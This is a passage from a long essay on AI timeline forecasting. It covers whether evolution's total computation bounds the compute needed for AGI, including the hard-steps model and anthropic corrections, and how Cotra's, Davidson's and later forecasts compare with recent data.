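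The same reasoning applies when an ability evolves separately in several lineages, which biologists call convergent evolution. Our existence requires the ability to have evolved in our ancestors, but not in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be about as intelligent as the non-human great apes.

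This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. But it may have needed such luck to produce the simple nervous system. All animals with eyes use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which their common ancestor already had. The ancestor we share with octopuses may similarly have had some obscure feature that let its descendants evolve intelligent brains, and that feature may have been very hard to evolve.

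One reader raised a different kind of shared luck. Older fossil data suggest that land animals' brains hardly grew relative to their bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, and began to grow only after the asteroid impact and mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same disaster that we do. But AI developers don't need a mass extinction to clear away competitors, and it is harder to see how one would have helped octopuses.

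We can't use convergent evolution to rule out luck in the step from ape-level to human intelligence, because that step is known to have happened only once. The absence of other examples is only weak evidence that the step was hard, since people have wiped out many species and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. Crows and octopuses may also have brains that work well at their present level but could never develop into anything like ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to other tasks.

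### Carter's improbable steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that when we evolved is also evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. Nobody can work out from biology how long intelligence takes to evolve on average, so he compared the unknown average with the lifetime of the Sun. If the average were much shorter, we should probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. It would be a coincidence if the two were about equal, because they depend on unrelated processes in biology and stellar physics. Carter concluded that the average is much longer. Intelligence would then almost never evolve before its star died, and where it did, it would probably evolve late in the star's life.

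Robin Hanson uses a model in which evolution has to pass a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. He compares this to giving people one hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error, when we hear only about those who succeed. A lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will both seem to have opened in a fraction of an hour, because anyone who took longer failed.

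The model also predicts when the steps should happen. If a planet is habitable for a time *T* and needs *n* hard steps, step number *m* happens on average at

*m* × *T* ÷ (*n* + 1),

as Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, explains. The steps are evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between any two. The chance that a successful planet finishes within a fraction *f* of its habitable period is *f* to the power *n*. The table assumes that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion left, so *f* is 0.8.

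| Hard steps | Average gap between steps (billion years) | Chance of finishing as early as Earth did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |

Carter allowed only one or two hard steps because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun shone steadily, about ten billion years. Later estimates of the habitable period are shorter, which allows more steps. But a history with dozens of hard steps is still very unlikely, so luck probably didn't speed up evolution throughout the whole period from the first cells to people.

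The model limits the number of hard steps, but it can't measure how hard each one was. It also misses luck that doesn't affect how long evolution takes. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve on a planet always shuts out later designs, and most possible designs can never support human-level intelligence. Most planets would then never reach that level, while the lucky ones would have a timeline just like ours. AI developers are better placed to avoid this trap because they can abandon a design and start again.

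### The last six million years

Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. If there were five hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that another of them happened in the six million years before it is about half a percent.

One hard step would still be enough to make the upper limit unreliable. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a scenario in which human intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve, and a hard part, which evolution found by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy part to work with the hard part. In that case, designing AGI from scratch may be practically impossible, and developers would have to copy the hard part from the brain.

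A hard step is unlikely to happen soon after it first becomes possible, so the timing counts against one if the step depended on something that had evolved recently. Suppose the step needed hands, which the essay dates to about 100 million years ago, and could have happened at any time until trees die out in about 600 million years. It then happened in the first seventh of the available time, which is early but not remarkable. If it needed the brain of a great ape, perhaps 15 million years old, it happened in the first 2% or so, which is unlikely for a hard step.

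The essay's reasons for thinking there was a hard part are analogies with problems that computers can't solve efficiently. A reader pointed out that such problems can still be easy at the sizes that matter in practice, and the author agreed. The author later called the essay's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". The essay describes a way the upper limit could fail, but gives little reason to think that it does.

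### Whether people could have evolved sooner

Carter could think of no reason why intelligence would be delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that it was delayed because Earth was unsuitable for people for most of its history. In the version published in *Science Advances* in 2025, they estimate that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for people for the last 9% of its history. Open fires need more oxygen, about 88% of today's level.

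They discuss five candidate hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The steps are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, which fits Carter's model quite well. Each step also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason to think them improbable.

Mills and colleagues reply that an event can look unique for other reasons. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available space and resources. For example, biologists once thought that only one lineage of complex cells had turned captured bacteria into permanent structures for photosynthesis, but later recognised that an amoeba had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species of amoeba are known, compared with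 over 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but don't claim to have disproved it. If they are right, our late arrival is no longer a reason to think that intelligence is improbable. Intelligence could still be hard to evolve, because even a planet with enough oxygen might be very unlikely to produce people.

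Watson keeps the hard steps but allows for slow changes in the environment. Photosynthesis took roughly half a billion years to fill the air with oxygen, and more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and large animals. With these delays, his model suggests only two or three hard steps. As a rough check, subtracting 1.5 billion years of delay from a habitable period of 5.5 billion leaves 4 billion. Three steps would divide that into four gaps of one billion years each, close to how long Earth will remain habitable.

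The two steps for which Watson makes the strongest case, photosynthesis and complex cells, both came long before the first neurons. Luck in those steps doesn't affect the 1e41 FLOP estimate, because an AI developer doesn't need to evolve either one.

### The size of the correction

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion, tries to estimate how much more computation would be needed if evolution on Earth was lucky to produce intelligence. Multiplying 1e41 by the number of planets for each one where intelligence evolves assumes that a developer restarts evolution from the beginning each time. Letting one run continue for longer may take much less computation, because the run keeps the steps already completed.

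Suppose intelligence takes two hard steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of happening in the time available. Getting both would take about a million separate reruns, but a single run a thousand times as long would have a good chance of passing both in turn. In general, doubling the length of a run doubles a small chance of success once for each hard step. If the odds on one planet are one in 10^*k* and there are *n* hard steps, the correction is about *k* ÷ *n* orders of magnitude.

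The discussion bases its odds on Hanson's estimate that civilisations which spread visibly through space start about a billion light years apart. A volume that size contains around 1e20 planets, so the discussion puts the chance of success on each planet at about one in 1e20. The table shows the rule applied to these odds and to the two earlier examples.

| Chance of success per planet | 1 hard step | 2 hard steps | 3 hard steps | 10 hard steps |
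|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| One in 1e20 | 20 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| One in 1e1000 | 1,000 | 500 | 333 | 100 |

*Orders of magnitude to add to the computation of one run*

For odds of one in 1e20, the discussion favours the smallest correction, a factor of about 100, because it uses Hanson's estimate of about ten hard steps. The rule is approximate, and a fuller calculation gives a factor of about 200. Watson's estimate of two or three steps would give a correction of 7 to 10 orders of magnitude. Evidence for few hard steps therefore makes the correction larger for the same overall odds, because each step must then be less likely.

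However, only steps that came after the first neurons should count. The next table shows how much the correction depends on when the lucky steps happened and which rule one accepts.

| Assumption | Orders of magnitude to add to 1e41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| SIA, with at least a few civilisations in each galaxy | 0 to about 10 |
| SSA, with all the hard steps before neurons | 0 |
| SSA, odds of one in 1e20 over three equally hard steps, one of them after neurons | about 7 |
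| SSA, odds of one in 1e20, all from one step after neurons | 20 |
| SSA, with no other evidence about the odds | no limit |

The SIA range assumes about 100 billion stars per galaxy, and its upper end applies only if all the improbability comes from a single step after neurons evolved. The choice of rule matters most in the last row, where SIA practically rules out odds like one in 1e1000, while SSA leaves them as likely as they seemed beforehand. Evidence from octopuses and crows is useful under either rule, but it doesn't cover the origin of neurons or the last step to human intelligence.

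Evidence from AI avoids the selection effect. People would exist whether or not gradient descent could teach a machine to recognise objects or write software, so these successes are informative in the same way as sonar. Developers have reproduced those abilities with far less than 1e41 FLOP, however much luck evolution needed to produce them. One participant in the discussion thought the success of deep learning made evolution's total compute irrelevant. Another replied that the models of the time were not strong evidence against AGI needing around 1e40 FLOP. Models have since gained many more abilities, leaving fewer that might still require a lucky step. The correction for the selection effect could still be large if such a step produced an ability that models lack, such as learning a profession over several years.

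## From compute estimates to dates, and how the dates have fared

A forecaster who has estimated how much computation advanced AI needs must still estimate when developers will have that much. The usual method multiplies three quantities that grow over time:

effective compute = dollars spent on one training run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

The last factor measures how much less computation a task takes than it did in some base year. If 2024 methods reach a given test score with a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 methods needed, a 2024 run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 1e27 effective FLOP. The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the requirement.

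In her 2020 model, Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that amount to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. According to Epoch AI, she also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

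Cotra had a probability distribution for the compute requirement instead of a single number, so for each year she added up the probability of the requirements that developers could afford to meet. The total was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It passed 50% in 2052, but she rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. With the evolution anchor alone, the probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2090, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. These dates are for a demanding target, transformative AI, which Cotra defined in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

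### One requirement, two rates of growth

The calculation is easy to repeat with a constant rate of growth. GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 3e23 FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a requirement *R* after

log(*R* ÷ 3e23) ÷ log(*g*) years.

Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, both expected growth of 3.6 times a year, and that Epoch AI's data show growth of 10.7 times a year. Reaching 1e34 FLOP, a requirement near the middle of Cotra's anchors, takes 10.5 orders of magnitude of growth. This takes 18.9 years at the slower rate (0.556 orders of magnitude a year) and 10.2 years at the faster one (1.029 orders of magnitude a year).

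| Requirement (FLOP) | Nearest anchor | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| 1e31 | Neural network, short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| 1e34 | Neural network, medium horizon | 2039 | 2030 |
| 1e38 | Neural network, long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| 1e41 | Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The growth rate affects the date more here than a difference of seven orders of magnitude in the compute requirement. At the faster rate, effective compute reaches the 1e41 FLOP estimate for evolution two years before it reaches 1e34 FLOP at the slower rate.

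These constant rates are only illustrative, because nobody could pay for some of the runs they imply. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, so GPT-3's training would have cost about $3 million. On her assumptions, cheaper chips and better algorithms each multiply effective compute by about 1.3 a year. For effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, spending would also have to double every year. The run that reached 1e41 FLOP in 2052 would then cost about $26,000 trillion, roughly 500 times the size of the American economy by that date.

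Cotra's limit on spending rules this out. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2042, and can then grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Her other limits take effect later. Algorithms stop improving after about 45 years, and computation stops getting cheaper after about 50, when a dollar buys 1e23 FLOP. By 2090, 1% of GDP would be about $1.6 trillion, enough to buy 1.6e35 FLOP. If algorithms had improved by a factor of about 260,000 by then (a doubling every 2.5 years for 45 years), effective compute would be about 4e40 FLOP. This is just short of the evolution anchor's median, so the probability levels off near 50%.

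The faster rate also leads to an impossible budget for evolution's total, though a much less absurd one. If chips give 35% more computation per dollar each year, a run of 1e41 FLOP in 2037 would cost about $50 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. A run of 1e34 FLOP in 2030, the early date for the middle anchors, would cost about $70 billion, which is within Cotra's limit.

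### How the inputs compare with the data

Cotra's forecast of the computation in the largest training run of 2025 was close. She assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so the $1 billion run she expected in 2025 would use 4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used 5e26 FLOP. Two errors partly cancelled out, because the run cost half as much as she expected but each dollar bought two and a half times as much computation.

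Other forecasters did worse with more recent data. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. Grok 4 cost 14 times as much a year later. With their inputs, the model gives a median of about 2090. (This uses all six anchors, so it is a coincidence that the date matches the one for evolution alone.)

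The superforecasters did come closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, where her error was largest. The table converts the main estimates of that progress into yearly gains.

| Estimate | Time for the requirement to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six methods of solving older computing problems, from a 2013 study | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
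| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5 times |
| Epoch AI, published in 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI, as used in 2025 | about 7.5 months | 3 times |

The image-recognition figure was Cotra's main evidence. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had trained networks from several years until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on a clear benchmark such as image recognition, but nobody could yet test a method on a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

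A gain of 1.3 times a year makes algorithms about five times as efficient after six years, and a gain of 3 times makes them about 700 times as efficient. Alexander attributes the difference to the choice of task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet but still had a lot to discover about training the largest models.

The higher estimate is also uncertain. Some critics say that Epoch AI mistakes more efficient ways of running existing models for better ways of training new ones. Crox, who audited Davidson's model, also reports two criticisms from David Schneider-Joseph, which point in opposite directions. The first is that tests on small models may understate progress, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs at large sizes but loses to them at small ones. The second is that some gains come from adjusting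 settings for one family of models and don't carry over to the next, so counting them would overstate progress. If such effects are large, a single multiplier may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress.

### Cotra's change of mind

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives several reasons for the change, but they do not include data showing faster algorithmic progress.

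Her main reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because it could quickly help build more general ones. For example, if AI made the field ten times as productive, ten years of human work would take one year.

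A system that only does AI research may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Cotra had favoured the longer horizons because she expected training for this ability to need long stretches of experience before each piece of feedback. She now gave significant weight to the possibility that training would take about as much computation as scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain.

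She also corrected the price of computation. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had based her estimate on, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to keep their chips busier. Together, these meant a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. At growth of 3.6 times a year, a tenfold correction moves a date by less than two years.

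One reader pointed out that Cotra's new probabilities rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that the spending boom could not last unless it produced transformative AI. By the 2040s or 2050s, she argued, training runs would already cost tens of billions of dollars, and budgets would be hard to increase further. The limit on spending had shaped her old forecast in much the same way.

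Cotra's forecast also depended heavily on the size of the brain. In 2022 researchers found that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Cotra had set the size of her model from estimates of the brain, so under her method the finding meant that training needed more data and therefore more computation. A reader found it strange that a more efficient way of training should make anyone expect AI later. The objection is a good one, because an engineer who can reach the same ability with a smaller model has no reason to build a brain-sized one.

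### The audit of Davidson's model

Davidson added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach. In his model, AI that can do part of researchers' work speeds up progress in chips and algorithms before any system can do all of that work. He estimated that AI that can perform all economic tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of them.

Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, gives 2040 as the original date in Davidson's model for AI that could perform every task in the economy, while Alexander puts Davidson's median at 2043. Crox replaced the original growth rates with Epoch AI's. The computation developers used was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year instead of Davidson's 2.5-fold. This cuts the time needed to gain a factor of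 ten from 30 months to 11, so progress towards a fixed requirement is only 2.7 times as fast, although Crox describes the new growth rate as five times faster.

Crox also lowered the requirement, from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, by starting from the abilities of existing models instead of from biology:

1. The best models of late 2024 had used about 1e27 effective FLOP, counting algorithmic gains from 2022.
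2. Companies could use them to automate perhaps 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research. He takes 2.5%.
3. On Davidson's estimates, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, so a model at 2.5% has a little over five to go.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
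| Average of Crox's three scenarios | about 2030 |

The second step is the weak one, and Crox admits it is hard to support with data. He cites a METR test in which models matched researchers given about four hours for the same problems, and interviews in which researchers disagreed about how soon AI would automate much of their work. In his most conservative scenario, the figure is 1%, the gap is eight orders of magnitude and progress slows sharply, which gives a date of about 2035. In his most aggressive scenario, AI performs every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

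Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. This overstates the effect of the growth rates, which alone bring the date forward only to late 2034. Alexander gives growth of 10.7 times a year where Crox gives 12, which makes little difference, and 3.6 where Crox gives 2.5, which matters more. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5. Alexander uses 3.6 for the growth of actual computation in Epoch AI's data too, so one of his two figures may be a mistake.

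### Alexander's verdict and a dissent

Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about almost everything except the speed of algorithmic progress, which he puts at 200% a year instead of her 30%. She correctly expected AI to improve smoothly as developers used more computation. He thinks her forecast would have come very close to the dates people now expect if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly.

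The simple calculation above supports him. If the rate of 3.6 times a year includes her 30% for algorithms, replacing only that part with a threefold gain moves the date for 1e34 FLOP from 2039 to about 2031. Using the image-recognition result without reducing it would have moved the date only to about 2036. Her caution therefore explains about three years of the error, and the rest came from relying on a single study of an easier task.

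Alexander also criticises the spread of Cotra's forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. He cites Hobbhahn, who had said the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the trends it depended on most. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given more weight to early dates.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, suspects that social pressure had largely settled the date in advance. The reader suggests that if Cotra had used a better estimate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable result. The reader doesn't accuse her of dishonesty, but points out that she later moved in the same direction as the people around her and attributed the change mostly to thinking and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replies that she had little freedom to adjust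 this number, because hardly anyone else had studied the question. The reader answers that her 2022 update lists about five other changes that could have produced earlier dates.

Cotra had raised a similar worry. In her update she wrote that most of her friends expected AI soon, and that she constantly heard that her dates were too late but very rarely that they were too early. She also saw a pressure in the other direction, because a large change would make her earlier work look less reasonable. The published numbers don't show how much either pressure mattered. But the case shows that a long calculation involves enough judgements to produce several different dates.

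### What the record does not test

The audit tested predictions of how fast spending, prices and algorithms would change, but not the estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs, because nobody has built transformative AI. Alexander is comparing one forecast with others when he says that the corrected date of 2030 matches current expectations. Moravec's later forecasts were also fairly accurate about hardware, but much less accurate about what machines would do with it.

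The faster growth does cast doubt on the lower anchors. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, GPT-6 Astra's training run fell short of the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has instead tripled every year since 2020, the run's 1e27 FLOP are equivalent to about 7e29, roughly 70 times that median, yet the economy has not started to double every two and a half years. Either the lifetime anchor is too low or the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. The next anchor's median is 1e31 FLOP by the figures used above and about 1e32 in Epoch AI's summary. That is 14 to 140 times the run's adjusted compute, or about one to two years of growth at 10.7 times a year.

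Alexander considers the next anchor, with a horizon of seconds, already ruled out because METR has found that models can do most tasks that take people seconds and have made substantial progress on tasks that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback. A model trained with feedback every few seconds might still learn to do a task that takes a day. If anything, the success of language models on longer tasks is a reason to take short horizons more seriously.

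Evolution's total is still 11 orders of magnitude above Astra's run, if that run is counted as 7e29 FLOP. Crox expects serious obstacles from energy at about 1e29 FLOP of actual computation, from a shortage of data at about 1e30, and from delays in moving information around data centres at about 1e31. Even if a developer reached 1e31, algorithms would have to become ten billion times as efficient as in 2020 to make up the difference. At a threefold gain each year, that would take until about 2041.

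### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters have stopped estimating how much total computation AI needs and instead extrapolate its abilities. The most common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete in METR's tests. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumed in 2025 that this length doubles every 170 days. It calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, and thought automation might be substantially speeding up AI research by then. Four years allow 8.6 doublings, or a factor of about 390, so the calculation starts from tasks of roughly 25 minutes.

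Forecasters using this method don't have to estimate a brain's speed or the computation evolution used, but they still have to guess a threshold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters that includes Kokotajlo, estimated that AI would seriously begin to speed up its own development once it could complete tasks between a few weeks and a few months long. He warns that this may not correspond exactly to METR's measure.

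Models have now reached the limit of what METR can measure. In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, more than three doublings above that. Forecasters who extrapolate to month-long tasks must assume that the trend continues through a range where nobody can yet check it.

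One alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In early November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the index. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Redwood Research treats the index and effective compute as two possible measures of progress, and expects 2026 to bring a good deal more progress than 2025. But an index doesn't show what score would be enough to transform the economy.

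Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, forecast a series of milestones instead of a single date. One is an "automated coder", which does all the coding for AI development, and another is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Lifland gives a median in the early 2030s for full automation of coding, and reports that Kokotajlo's is 2029. Lifland expects superintelligence about two years after full automation of coding, and Kokotajlo expects it about one year after. These dates precede the group's April 2026 update, which estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

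These methods now make almost no use of evolution's total computation. Biology still has a smaller role in Davidson's model, where one of seven considerations behind the gap between partial and full automation is how animal behaviour changes with brain size. The evolution anchor also had little effect on Cotra's original date. Alexander says removing every anchor except the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

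### The range of current forecasts

Surveys of experts give later dates than most of these models. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because a survey records only the answers, some respondents may still have evolution or the brain in mind.

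At the other extreme, Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research put the chance of that at about 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. A reader on Astral Codex Ten quotes a forecast of a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and offers to bet against what it implies for employment.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
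|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Crox, with Davidson's model | AI able to do every economic task | about 2030 |
| Lifland | Full automation of coding | early 2030s |
| Cotra, in 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Superforecasters, in 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, in 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

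Much of this spread comes from differing definitions. A company could automate its coding years before AI outperformed strong professionals in every office job, and the economy might take longer still to respond. Hadshar found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply, but less than a 4% chance of economic growth above 15% in a single year. Cotra's target of an economy that doubles every two and a half years requires growth of about 32% a year.
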